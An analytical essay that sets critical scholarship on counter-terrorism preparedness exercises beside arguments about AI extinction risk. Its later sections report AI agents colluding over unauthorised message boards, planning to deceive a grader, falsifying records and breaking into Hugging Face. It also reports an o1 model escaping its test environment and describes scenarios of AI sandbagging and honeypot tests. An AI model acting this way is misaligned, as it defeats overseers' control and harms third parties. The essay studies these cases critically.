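Britain's National Counter Terrorism Security Office created Project Argus for people who manage crowded places. By July 2008 it had held an estimated 460 sessions with twenty to fifty participants each, so roughly 9,000 to 23,000 people had attended. It had separate versions for shops, the night-time economy, hotels, and architects and designers.

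Police security advisers ran the sessions with the fire and ambulance services and local emergency planners. They began by telling the audience that the next terrorist attack was "a question of when, not if". Then they played a film of a busy place, such as a shopping centre or a nightclub. In the film a bomb exploded and the screen went blank. The participants, sitting in groups, had to decide what to do while the sound of screaming played.

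They then went through the response in time order. In the first five minutes they were supposed to communicate with the people around them. By fifteen minutes somebody should have been "taking control", by forty minutes people should have been reassuring one another, and by two hours they should have been working with the emergency services. The discussion then turned to business continuity and the return to normal. Anyone calling for help had to remember the mnemonic CHALET, for casualties, hazards, access, location, emergency services required and type of explosion.

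Aradau argues that these exercises have more in common with myth than with imagination. Argus shares its name with the hundred-eyed giant of Greek legend, although the name also stands for "Area Reinforcement Gained Using Scenarios". Other British exercises were called Osiris, Kali and Atlantis. Her argument comes from the German philosophers Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, who held that myth and modern reason both grew out of fear of the unknown, and that reason sinks back into myth when it can only repeat what already exists. Although planners advertise exercises as a way of imagining the unimaginable, participants treat the attack as fate, respond with rituals and know how it will end. Aradau says that exercises work in the future anterior, in which the attack *will have been*. Participants don't explore several possible futures, let alone imagine a different kind of society.

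Aradau ends with a scenario by the US National Intelligence Council, in which a fictional grandson of bin Laden boasts in 2020 of the confusion that a new caliphate has caused among its enemies. He cites, among other evidence, that histories of the early caliphs have become bestsellers on Amazon. Aradau remarks that whatever else collapses, "we will still have Amazon.com".

Exercises also leave out the causes of attacks. In the retail version of Argus, the bomber shouts "Allah Akbar", but the advisers call such a man a person carrying a device, and participants learn nothing about who he is or what he wants. In a session for architects, the advisers played a fictional BBC broadcast that blamed the attack on the buildings' architects.

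The slogan "when, not if" is less mystical than Aradau makes it, because any steady risk becomes a near certainty over enough time. If a country has a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack each year, it has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one in ten years and an 87 per cent chance in forty. Another attack somewhere in Britain was close to certain, but an attack on one particular shopping centre in Doncaster, where Aradau sat in on a session, was very unlikely even over a century. The advisers repeated a statement that was true of Britain to the managers of individual buildings, who could easily have taken it to be about their own.

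The planners also still considered how likely events were. Aradau quotes the London Fire Brigade explaining that it rehearses worst cases because this also prepares the emergency services for similar but smaller events "which are more likely to occur". Participants in Argus also received a leaflet warning that nearly one business in five suffers a major disruption every year. Aradau writes that preparedness "challenges or replaces" statistical calculation, but her own examples show at most that it challenges it.

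### Places without a past

In *The Time/Space of Preparedness* (2012), Aradau and van Munster connect the missing causes to a longer history of how people have thought about the future. European Christians once expected one great future event, the Second Coming. From the sixteenth century, philosophers began to treat the future as something people could predict and prepare for, and insurers later made a business of it. The next terrorist attack does not fit this tradition, because nobody can say when it will come. The state cannot control time, so it secures the places where an attack might happen and leaves out the history behind it. DIIS's *How do we prepare for the 'next terrorist attack'?* (2012), a summary from van Munster's institute, says that thinking about the future "often boils down to the spatial management" of access, exits, surveillance and movement.

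Participants in Argus track the time throughout the session, but the clock starts with the explosion. Vigilance campaigns reach back a little further, perhaps some weeks, because police tell the public that terrorists make trial visits to their targets. Neither covers the years in which somebody became willing to kill strangers.

Whether this is a fault depends on what one expects from an exercise. A fire drill doesn't teach people why arson happens, and a nightclub manager probably gains more from finding the second exit than from a lecture on Middle Eastern politics. Officials had assigned the question of why people turn to violence to the Prevent programme, which many scholars think handled it badly. By Aradau and van Munster's own method, fair criticism would address the whole dispositif rather than one exercise in Doncaster.

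Their argument also applies less widely than the book's title suggests. Climate policy mostly addresses causes, by cutting emissions. Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth*, which Aradau and van Munster discuss for the scene in which he rides up to the top of a soaring graph, explains at length where the carbon dioxide comes from.

### What a rehearsal can find out

Even if its ending is fixed, a tabletop exercise like Argus can reveal facts about the participants' own premises that were not written into it, for instance that the only staff list is on a computer inside the building they have just evacuated in the scenario. It cannot show that the radios will fail, because nobody uses one. It also cannot test the exercise's own assumptions, such as that the emergency services will arrive within two hours.

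Live exercises can reveal more, including problems that their scripts do not contain. In May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and firefighters took more than two hours to reach the scene. The public inquiry found that a large exercise in the area a year earlier had already exposed serious failures of communication between the police and the other emergency services. The organisations involved had failed to correct them.

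Aradau's own evidence includes a similar discovery. She cites a simulated aircraft accident in which passengers at the front of the cabin stayed in their seats, waiting for two crew members who were supposed to be dead to lead them. For her, this shows that training people to be alert can leave them passive. It is also a useful and apparently unplanned finding about evacuations. It may not be reliable, since passengers would recognise a real corpse more easily than a volunteer pretending to be dead. People sometimes behave differently in a rehearsal than they would in a real emergency, and safety tests of AI models have a similar problem.

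Aradau's 2010 essay describes participants as automaton-like, but in the 2011 book Aradau and van Munster stress that exercises work through pleasure as well as fear, and that organisers encourage people to improvise. At a football stadium in Groningen, in the Netherlands, 1,500 people played rioting hooligans. One of them said later that nobody had told them how far to go. When they ran out of tennis balls to throw at the police, they threw stones and started shoving police vehicles, and the man in charge, Jan-Peter Alberts, called the exercise off. He refused to call it a failure and spoke of the lessons learned about preparing for the unexpected. That could be an excuse, but the participants had done something he did not expect, and it is difficult to see them as automata. Kaufmann (2015), in *Exercising emergencies*, considers whether people whom such exercises train in resilience are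 only ever carrying out a programme.

### The missing verdict

Critics reviewed the book mostly favourably. Peter Adey, in *Radical Philosophy*, praised its "cutting and quite thrilling critiques of Western security practices". The reviewer in *Society and Space* wanted an ethical verdict and noted that Aradau and van Munster do not predict where this way of governing might lead.

Aradau and van Munster are critical, however, writing that relying on the senses in this way hinders our understanding of catastrophes, and Aradau's essay on preparedness is hostile throughout. But they give no standard for judging one exercise better than another, and they don't say what a town with a suspect dam ought to do instead. Their challenge to readers to think about an alternative politics of catastrophe is not much use to an emergency planner.

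The omission also made them easy to misread. The same reviewer thought they were championing imagination as a new kind of knowledge, and explained that simulating a catastrophe lets people react better when a real one comes. That is close to what the police advisers told the shopkeepers in Doncaster.

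## How human extinction differs from the next terrorist attack

The police advisers in Doncaster ended their sessions with the return to normal, which made sense because a town can recover from a bombing. *Existential Risks* (2002), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is about disasters that allow no such return. It sorts dangers by how many people they affect and how badly. A danger can be personal, local or global, and either endurable or terminal. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom calls a danger existential when it is both global and terminal, meaning that it would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently destroy most of its potential. The attacks of 11 September were a local disaster by this classification. Even a Nazi-style empire that ruled for a decade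 would count as endurable because humanity could eventually recover, although Bostrom adds that this would not make it acceptable.

Humanity will eventually die out whatever anybody does, because the universe will become unable to support life. Greaves therefore argues in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the catastrophe is premature extinction, not extinction as such. A disaster that permanently ruined humanity's prospects, such as a tyranny that never ended, would also be existential, even if people survived it.

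Bostrom's list of ways humanity could suddenly go extinct included "badly programmed superintelligence", meaning that people build a machine far cleverer than themselves and give it the wrong goal. He ranked the list roughly by probability and put this fourth, just below the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off.

By 2023 the people building AI were issuing similar warnings. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, announced a one-sentence statement in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023): "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, but no leader of Meta did. The signatories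 did not say how AI might kill everyone, how likely this was, or who should do what about it. DW noted in *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) that the preamble was more than twice as long as the statement. According to the preamble, experts found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI, and a short statement might help.

### No earlier case

Terrorist attacks recur, so officials can talk about "the next" one, and Aradau and van Munster use the phrase in a chapter title. Human extinction could happen only once. The three dangers in the 2023 statement have very different histories. Pandemics have a long record. Nuclear weapons have destroyed two cities, but no two nuclear powers have ever fired them at each other. Extinction has no record, and no human archive could ever contain one. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, compared AI with pandemics,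 which he said the public was not thinking about before COVID-19. Insurers were already paying attention to them, however, and one of their suppliers had simulated about 2,000 pandemics.

Double infinity fits extinction better than it fits terrorism. Most terrorist attacks kill few people, they leave records, and insurers went back to covering them. Extinction would harm everyone, and there are no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Insurance against it would never pay out, because nobody would be left to claim.

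Conjecture works less well for AI extinction, because somebody who reads small signs of a coming AI catastrophe has no confirmed case to check them against. Morelli could learn how a master painted ears from pictures that everyone agreed were genuine, and police learn what to watch for from earlier plots.

We can still estimate some extinction risks without precedents. Our species is about 300,000 years old. If volcanoes, asteroids and diseases together had a 1 per cent chance of causing our extinction in every century, our chance of lasting this long would have been about one in twelve trillion (0.99³⁰⁰⁰). The natural risk must therefore be much smaller, although only a species that has survived can make this calculation. The same reasoning is of little use for a new technology, which we have not lived with for long.

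The first atomic test, in 1945, is a closer comparison with AI. Some of the bomb's designers had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. They had no earlier nuclear explosions from which to estimate the risk, so they calculated from the physics of colliding nuclei that it would not happen. Bostrom still calls this the first man-made existential risk, because he thinks people have to act on the best estimate available at the time, even if the danger later turns out to have been impossible.

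This puts him a little closer to the critical scholars than Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry suggest when they write that the field treats risks as "obdurate facts". He agrees that a risk depends on what people know, but not that it depends on how officials choose to represent it. For AI, the harder problem is that nobody has a theory of advanced AI as reliable as the physics the bomb designers used.

### No afterwards

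Aradau and van Munster describe planners who assume that the catastrophe will happen and prepare to deal with its consequences. Nobody can prepare for extinction in that way, because an extinction version of Project Argus would have no aftermath to rehearse. This part of the account therefore fails, at least for extinction in the strict sense. Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers collapses that leave survivors, and planners could prepare to supply them with food and electricity. An AI disaster might start slowly enough for people to intervene. Companies and governments could rehearse switching a system off, but they would be practising prevention rather than dealing with the consequences.

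Any response to extinction therefore has to come beforehand. Bostrom argues that people normally learn to manage dangers by trial and error, which is unworkable when no one would be left to learn from the first error. He asks for foresight and "decisive preventive action", accepting that such action will have moral as well as economic costs. He adds that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk. Blair made a similar case for the Iraq war. The logic of precaution is purer here than in counter-terrorism, where officials could still rely on emergency services if prevention failed.

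Aiming for zero risk also looks less foolish for extinction, because humanity cannot recover from it. A country can live for generations with a 5 per cent yearly chance of a serious attack, because it recovers each time. But if humanity faced a constant yearly extinction risk of only 0.1 per cent, it would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting another thousand years (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). For humanity to last, the yearly risk must therefore fall towards zero over time. This does not mean that the risk has to be zero this year, or that every measure that would achieve this is justified.

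### Makers instead of suspects

Counter-terrorism police search for people who are hiding, whereas the companies that build the most advanced AI are publicly known, and their leaders signed the 2023 statement. In the usual account of securitization, a speaker warns the audience about somebody else, but Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were warning about their own products. A cynic might say that they wanted publicity, or rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow, but they may also have meant the warning.

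The account needs changing for AI extinction risk, because much of its moral force comes from the people precautionary measures target. Aradau and van Munster connect irreparable harm with "the infinite sanctioning of suspects", and their examples include Guantánamo Bay, the secret transfer of prisoners between countries and detention without trial. A prisoner at Belmarsh could not see the evidence against him, whereas an AI company can run its own tests, hire lawyers and lobby ministers. Asking the company to show that its product is safe resembles asking the same of a pesticide manufacturer, which few people regard as an abuse.

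Suspicion could return in two ways. First, the AI system itself could become the suspect. If it could tell when its makers were testing it and hide what it would otherwise do, its good behaviour in tests would prove little, much as the London bombers' unexceptional lives proved little. Second, somebody could use AI to kill on purpose. Bostrom's 2002 list included a "tyrant, terrorist, or lunatic" who releases an engineered virus. If AI made that easier, anybody with a computer could be a suspect, and the account would apply to AI with little change.

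### Sudden and accumulating catastrophes

The warnings described so far mostly concern a single terrible event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) uses the term "decisive hypothesis" for the view that an abrupt, large-scale event would wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In her main example, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make as many paper clips as possible. The machine has access to factories, supply chains and power grids, it keeps improving itself, and no other part of the system is strong enough to check it.

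Her alternative is the accumulative hypothesis, in which smaller disruptions caused by AI accumulate over time and wear down society's ability to recover, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. She illustrates it with a story set in 2035. Faked videos make it nearly impossible to tell what is true, and criminals link hacked household devices into networks that attack power stations. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and trading algorithms make markets unstable. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI cuts the electricity on three continents. Markets collapse and people riot. Governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a common response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

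Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have often collapsed, yet humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but the world recovered from it, so it is weak evidence that a collapse would be permanent. Her hypothesis is a more convincing account of how the world could have a very bad century than of how humanity could die out.

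Aradau and van Munster's concept of catastrophe easily covers the decisive kind, since they define a catastrophe as something that may strike suddenly and without warning. Many existential risk scholars make the same assumption. Kasirzadeh quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". In the 2035 story, only the blackout fits that description. A planner who began with the blackout would miss the years of damage that made it fatal. Aradau and van Munster criticised exercises like Argus for the same omission, but their own definition has a similar gap.

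One of Ewald's two infinities covered small, slow hazards, which Aradau and van Munster left out when they reworked the idea. Ewald's version would have been more useful here. The definition of existential risk does not mention speed, so it can include slow catastrophes. Bostrom even had a category of "whimpers", in which a future civilisation gradually loses everything that people now value.

Other parts of the account suit slow catastrophes rather well. Conjecture is a sensible way to look for erosion that no single statistic shows, and Kasirzadeh leaves open which signs would give early warning. There is also more data for calculation, because frauds, hacking and sudden market crashes happen often enough to count.

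Kasirzadeh suggests strict central control for decisive risks, perhaps with a treaty like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a network of local and regional bodies, similar to environmental agencies, for accumulative risks. She would also avoid connecting any one very powerful system to everything. The fear that catastrophe will justify concentrated power therefore applies mostly to responses to sudden catastrophe.

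### The nuclear realists

Aradau argued that officials who imagine disaster end up repeating the world they already have. *Reclaiming nuclear politics?* (Van Munster and Sylvest, 2014) later examined four writers who had imagined something worse and concluded instead that modern liberal society would destroy itself unless it rebuilt its foundations. The German philosopher Günther Anders, the international relations scholar John Herz, the American critic of technology Lewis Mumford and the British philosopher Bertrand Russell were responding to the hydrogen bomb between about 1952 and 1963. Van Munster and Sylvest call them "nuclear realists", though the four never formed a school or used the name.

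Anders thought that the wars and death camps of the twentieth century had turned the old saying that all men are mortal into "all men are exterminable", and that the hydrogen bomb had extended this to mankind as a whole. He also argued that the bomb was too big to be a weapon, since a weapon is a means to an end and the bomb would destroy the end as well. Russell agreed that war could no longer serve any political purpose. He compared the superpowers' policy of deterring each other to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses, and he meant to show that the game was mad. A year later Herman Kahn, the strategist who valued scenarios for disciplining the imagination, used the same comparison to argue for blind, automatic resolve.

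The four wanted people to imagine extinction because they thought it could make nuclear war a political problem again, after military strategists had turned it into a technical one for experts. Van Munster and Sylvest define this imagination as the ability to treat the future as something people can argue over and decide, and "not merely as a condition to be managed". This is the nearest van Munster comes to the alternative politics of catastrophe that the 2011 book only asked its readers to think about. His account of the danger also changed. In 2007 he and Aradau traced terrorism's catastrophic character to a contest over how to represent it, but in 2014 he and Sylvest wrote of "the absolute materiality of nuclear weapons". It is hard to avoid treating the danger as material when a bomb could kill everyone, and the same ought to apply to AI if the warnings are right.

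The four could imagine extinction, but their political judgment was not always good. Russell wanted a world government with a monopoly of force, and wrote that people must submit to it or die. In the late 1940s he had argued that the United States should threaten the Soviet Union with atomic bombs to make it submit. Herz thought that people would first have to see themselves as one group, and warned that governments could use the language of common humanity for their own purposes. Van Munster and Sylvest concede that the group's proposals for new institutions were disappointing and that its direct political influence was limited.

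Hendrycks, announcing the 2023 statement, asked for conversations like those nuclear scientists had before the atomic bomb existed. The nuclear realists would have wanted different people to take part. They stood outside the government and its think tanks, and Anders wrote that democracy means that "precisely the province beyond our professional competence should concern us". The 2023 statement drew its authority from famous scientists and the heads of AI companies, and its signatories did not criticise those companies or the governments competing to lead in AI. Someone who fears extinction may want to change the world, or may want its present leaders to have more resources for managing the risk.

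### Who speaks for humanity

Argus protected shopping centres and the war on terror protected states, which have owners or governments that can be held responsible. Humanity as a whole has no owner or government, and the account is less equipped to handle this difference than any other.

The international relations scholar Nathan Sears tried to fill the gap. In *International Politics in the Age of Existential Threats*, he argues that humanity's ability to destroy itself is a material revolution that overturns established truths about security. A tribute to him, *Nathan Sears*, lists nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics, climate change and artificial general intelligence among the dangers that define the new era. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) found the existing kinds of security policy inadequate for this era. National security protects states and human security protects individual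 people, but neither is designed for a danger to everyone at once. Treating such a danger as a national security problem could even make it worse. For example, a government that thinks its survival depends on leading in AI has a reason to hurry and skip safety tests.

Sears proposed "existential security" instead. Its object is humankind and its core value is survival. States and global institutions would provide it through resilience and mutual restraint, such as agreements not to build certain things. They would also plan across generations. Sears took the underlying logic from the Copenhagen School, and in his view it is the same whether a state or a species is under threat.

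Hobson and Corry credit Sears with bringing an explicit theory of security into a field that had mostly taken the concept for granted, but they doubt that the logic transfers so neatly. They point out that powerful people have often decided who counted as human and classed others as savages who belonged with nature. Talking about humanity as one endangered population also hides that some people create far more of the danger than others, and some are far more exposed to it.

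This objection is weaker for extinction than for other disasters, because extinction would kill everybody, and survival is about as widely shared an interest as people can have. But the burdens of securing it would be shared less evenly. A long halt to AI development would harm a country with good hospitals less than a country that hoped AI would make up for its shortage of doctors, and the first country would probably have more say in the decision.

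Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat, such as a missile already in flight, causes harm directly. A risk concerns the conditions that make future harm possible, such as the spread of the knowledge needed to build missiles. The emergency ends once somebody stops the missile, but the conditions for harm never entirely go away, so measures against them have no obvious end and can reach into ordinary life. Hobson and Corry cite Aradau and van Munster's 2011 book for this point, which is the part of the account that transfers best to existential risk. Sears wrote about "threats", while the 2023 statement uses "risk", which on this distinction is the kind of danger that justifies more measures for longer.

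Hobson and Corry's last objection concerns power. The Copenhagen School based its theory on how Cold War states talked about national survival, so applying that language to the whole planet may also bring in the idea of a planetary state. Hobson and Corry think it more likely that existential security would become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing hierarchy of nations. Later work on the framework suggests that this worry is reasonable. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, follows Sears in treating humanity as a single group worthy of collective survival, and recommends protecting it from nuclear weapons through a "common security" arrangement among the great powers. That may well be the only workable arrangement, since those powers own the weapons, but it leaves the decisions with the states that already make most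 of them.

Refusing to treat AI as a security matter does not keep power in check either. If the warnings are right, companies that build very capable systems will gain a great deal of power without anyone declaring an emergency. Hobson and Corry compare existential security with "normal" politics, though they add that such politics may not fully exist.

Their main example of where existential security could lead is Bostrom's Vulnerable World Hypothesis (2019). Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one at home from glass, metal and a battery. In any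 large population, a few people would have used it. According to the hypothesis, if people keep inventing things they will eventually draw a black ball, and civilisation will then probably be devastated unless it has much stronger policing and global government than today's. Bostrom sketches an extreme form of such policing, in which everyone wears a device that records them constantly, software sorts the recordings, and officers step in when something looks suspicious.

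Hobson and Corry describe the result as "pervasive planetary surveillance". This would extend to the whole world the surveillance of everybody that Aradau and van Munster found in one country after 2001. Bostrom's argument is more conditional than Hobson and Corry's summary implies. He does not claim to know that there is a black ball in the urn, and he treats the hypothesis as a reason for such measures that other reasons might outweigh. But Aradau and van Munster's 2007 article gives grounds for doubting that these qualifications would hold in practice. People who think that the worst case cannot be ruled out and must not happen do not need to know whether there is a black ball before they act.

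Whether this applies to AI depends largely on how many people could build a dangerous system. As long as building one takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a town, inspectors can watch a limited number of sites and leave everyone else alone. If a dangerous system could run on a laptop, governments would have to choose between watching everyone and living with the risk, and Hobson and Corry do not say which they would prefer.

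## Scenarios and evidence in warnings about AI extinction

The 2023 statement by AI company heads and scientists warned of extinction without explaining how it might happen. Two works published in 2025 tried to explain it. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented company month by month. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, wrote a book whose title states its thesis, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. From Aradau and van Munster's account, one would expect both works to rely on a vivid worst case that nobody can rule out.

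### A forecast told as a story

In *AI 2027*, a company called OpenBrain builds a series of AI agents, each of which speeds up work on the next. Chinese spies steal one of them in February 2027. By September the latest, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human and is secretly working against its makers. Researchers notice that it does some safety work better when they add random noise to its calculations, which suggests it had been doing the work badly on purpose. They want to stop using it, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. From October the story has two endings, one in which OpenBrain races on and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone, and another in which the company slows down and people stay in control.

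Detail makes the story believable, as it did for the British planners who gave their imaginary emergency a date and a light breeze. The spies copy Agent-2 in less than two hours by having about 25 servers each leak 4 per cent of it. These details make the theft feel like something that happened, but they don't help a reader judge whether an AI would want to kill anyone. Eli Lifland, one of the writers, said on the podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that a specific hypothesis can be worth working through even if it is unlikely. It is easy to underestimate how much detail lowers a story's probability. If a story needs five developments, and each has a 70 per cent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 17 per cent chance. That figure covers only one route, though, and other routes could lead to the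 same ending.

AI 2027 makes an argument that readers can assess separately from its story. It predicts that AI will soon do all the coding for AI research, because the length of coding task that AI can handle doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2024 and every four months after that. Automated coding will speed up research, and each system will help to build a faster successor. In the story, OpenBrain's research runs at one and a half times its normal speed in early 2026 and at about fifty times by September 2027. AI 2027 also predicts that trainers will reward agents for work that looks good to a grader, which outside a few checkable subjects is not the same as honest work, so capable agents will end up with goals nobody chose. Nobody will be able to confirm this by looking inside the agents, and companies in a race will keep using them because the evidence against them falls short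 of proof.

These premises have very different support. Kokotajlo and his co-writers extrapolated the first from measurements and the last from their view of how executives behave. They more or less acknowledge this, warning that their forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that the later stages could go five times faster or slower. They called 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Three months after publication they pushed back their median for fully automated coding by a year and a half, whereas the police advisers who ran Project Argus never had to revise their claim that an attack was a matter of "when, not if".

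AI 2027 was written one period at a time, without choosing the first ending in advance. Its writers then scrapped the result and started again, and they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. They added the slowdown ending afterwards because they wanted a more hopeful one. They call the racing version their best guess, so it is not a worst-case scenario in Aradau and van Munster's sense, even though it ends in human extinction.

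### An argument with a story inside it

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is built the other way round. Its middle chapters follow an AI named Sable that escapes from its makers, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that events would go like this, and their argument works without Sable. Soares went through it step by step with Mounk, in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, an interview by the political scientist Yascha Mounk. It comes down to five premises:

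1. Someone will build an AI that is better than the best human at every mental task, unless people prevent it. Soares does not say when, and he expects the present kind of model to reach a plateau before somebody finds the next big improvement.
2. Engineers grow such systems instead of designing them. They understand the process that adjusts trillions of numbers, but not the numbers that come out, so they cannot find and correct the line of code that causes bad behaviour.
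3. Training a system to solve hard problems also teaches it to behave as if it wanted things. It learns not to give up, to gather resources and to get round obstacles, and a person trying to switch it off is an obstacle.
4. What it pursues will be related to its training but will not match what its trainers intended.
5. A system far more capable than people, pursuing goals that have no place for them, would destroy them, and they could not stop it.

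Soares's best evidence for the third premise comes from a 2024 OpenAI test of a model called o1. In a hacking exercise, the model had to steal files from several servers, but the testers had forgotten to switch one on. The model found a way out of its test environment, started the server, and added a command that made the server output the file. Mounk suggested a milder reading, that the model had done what it was told in a way nobody had foreseen. Soares answered that he was describing behaviour, not inner desires. He compared the case to chess, where nobody can build a program that wins consistently but keeps throwing away its queen.

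His fourth premise rests on an analogy. Evolution "trained" our ancestors to pass on their genes, yet their descendants invented contraception and ice cream. Mounk pointed out that humans are doing rather well despite this. Soares replied that the problem is that they are doing well by their own standards, as an AI would also be content with its own odd tastes. The analogy is a reasonable warning, but it is a single case, and AI companies can test and retrain their models in ways that evolution could not.

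Both works therefore claim more than that extinction is possible. Dick Cheney wanted to treat a one per cent chance as a certainty, whereas Soares thinks that everybody's death is the most likely result of building superintelligence. If he is right, ordinary cost-benefit reasoning would be enough to justify stopping, without any special principle for acting under uncertainty. Critics can dispute his premises, but they cannot fairly say that he substitutes imagination for a judgment of likelihood.

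### Sixty years without an explosion

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, attacked the premises. He took both works to depend on a chain of three things: an AI that keeps improving itself, an AI with its own strategic awareness, and lethal, unfixable "misalignment", meaning goals that conflict with what people want. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the first, an "intelligence explosion", in 1965. Writing in November 2025, El Louadi found that nobody had observed any of the three. He thinks that talk of extinction distracts the public from harms already visible, such as lost jobs and the concentration of computing power in a few companies.

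Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is weaker evidence against Good than it sounds, because for most of that time no machine could write a useful program, and even people who believed him would have expected to see nothing. El Louadi's charts add little support. He calculated his line of "observed" progress from the growth of computing power and a formula that assumes smooth returns, so it could not have shown an acceleration even if one had happened. He also points out that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while research spending rose nearly fivefold. But scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so the gains have to shrink as scores rise.

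His argument about conduct was stronger. He wrote that today's models flatter their users, which is excessive deference rather than the cold pursuit of power that the extinction argument predicts. The o1 episode had already cast some doubt on this view, and a much larger episode seven months after he wrote made it very hard to defend.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that researchers had published in May. In each task, an AI agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of data. The researchers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets are impossible to break in the intended way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be sealed off from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reconstructs what they did in *Brief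 independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI reading the records, and took no payment.

On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders in a shared software store, where other agents could read the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. They soon worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any task, and could have got full marks by submitting it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that a grader would check the record of their work and reject a flag obtained by cheating. Hundreds of agents spent days preparing to deceive this grader, although OpenAI was not using one.

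The agents tried to swap the target programs for easier ones, find out how the scoring worked, and falsify their own records. Some that were near the end of their budgets risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn something. They hoped to find clues about the scoring in records of earlier test runs at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next morning it uploaded a malicious dataset that extracted unrelated files from a company server, and by the afternoon another agent could run its own programs on Hugging Face's machines.

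About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Among 533 that had been active there for some hours beforehand, more than 90 per cent joined, even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and wrong. One declined because it judged the plan malicious, according to a LessWrong discussion, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. Most of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

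METR found that the agents were mostly trying to understand the scoring, since they already had a way to produce the answers. Early accounts, including a 22 July report by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, said that the model had broken in to steal the answers.

The break-in is the best evidence so far for Soares's third premise. The agents collected credentials, administrator rights and outside computing power because these were useful, though OpenAI had not asked them to. This contradicts El Louadi's picture of models that merely flatter people. His claim that nobody had seen strategic behaviour no longer holds either, since the agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and kept projects going for days.

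It is much weaker evidence for the fourth premise. The agents were still trying to pass the test OpenAI had set, which fits Mounk's milder reading, although their instructions allowed them to use only the intended flaw. Nothing in the record suggests that they wanted to hurt anyone. Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Some gave up their own runs for the group, which one would not expect of a machine bent on survival. *AI 2027* had anticipated this, however. In the story, single copies of Agent-4 do not care about being shut down, and only the collective tries to preserve itself. The agents METR studied showed the same indifference, but in the days it studied they showed no plan for the group to outlast the test. When Hugging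 Face revoked their access, one agent supposed that the server was overloaded and decided to wait.

The episode also gives some evidence about how easily people could catch a worse one. Kokotajlo and his co-writers assumed that by 2027 AI systems would reason in a code that humans could not read, and wrote that their story would be more optimistic if the systems still reasoned in plain English. METR could read the agents' reasoning, in which they discussed cheating quite openly, but nobody had read it in time. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. After their activity caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI investigated and wiped the store. It restarted its experiments on 7 July, and the new board appeared the next day.

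METR's evidence has limits too. The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also powered about 5 per cent of the agents. They could not rule out that it had misled them. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question most relevant to extinction risk, which is whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

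### Staged tests

ExploitGym was meant to measure hacking skill, but its impossible tasks accidentally tested conduct too, because an agent that could not succeed honestly had to choose between failing and cheating. Researchers also build such situations on purpose and call them honeypots. *AI 2027* describes two. In one, the model learns that the employee who monitors it is on sick leave. In the other, an activist offers to smuggle the model onto an unmonitored computer.

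Honeypots resemble Project Argus in that both stage an event that has not happened yet. But everyone at an Argus session knew how the scene would end, whereas a honeypot is only worth building if the researchers do not know what the model will do. Researchers can also erase the model's memory and rerun the scene with one detail changed, which was not possible with the shopkeepers of Doncaster. The riot exercise in Groningen, which got out of hand, is a closer comparison here. Its volunteers had no clear limits, whereas ExploitGym's instructions set some, which makes the agents' conduct more revealing.

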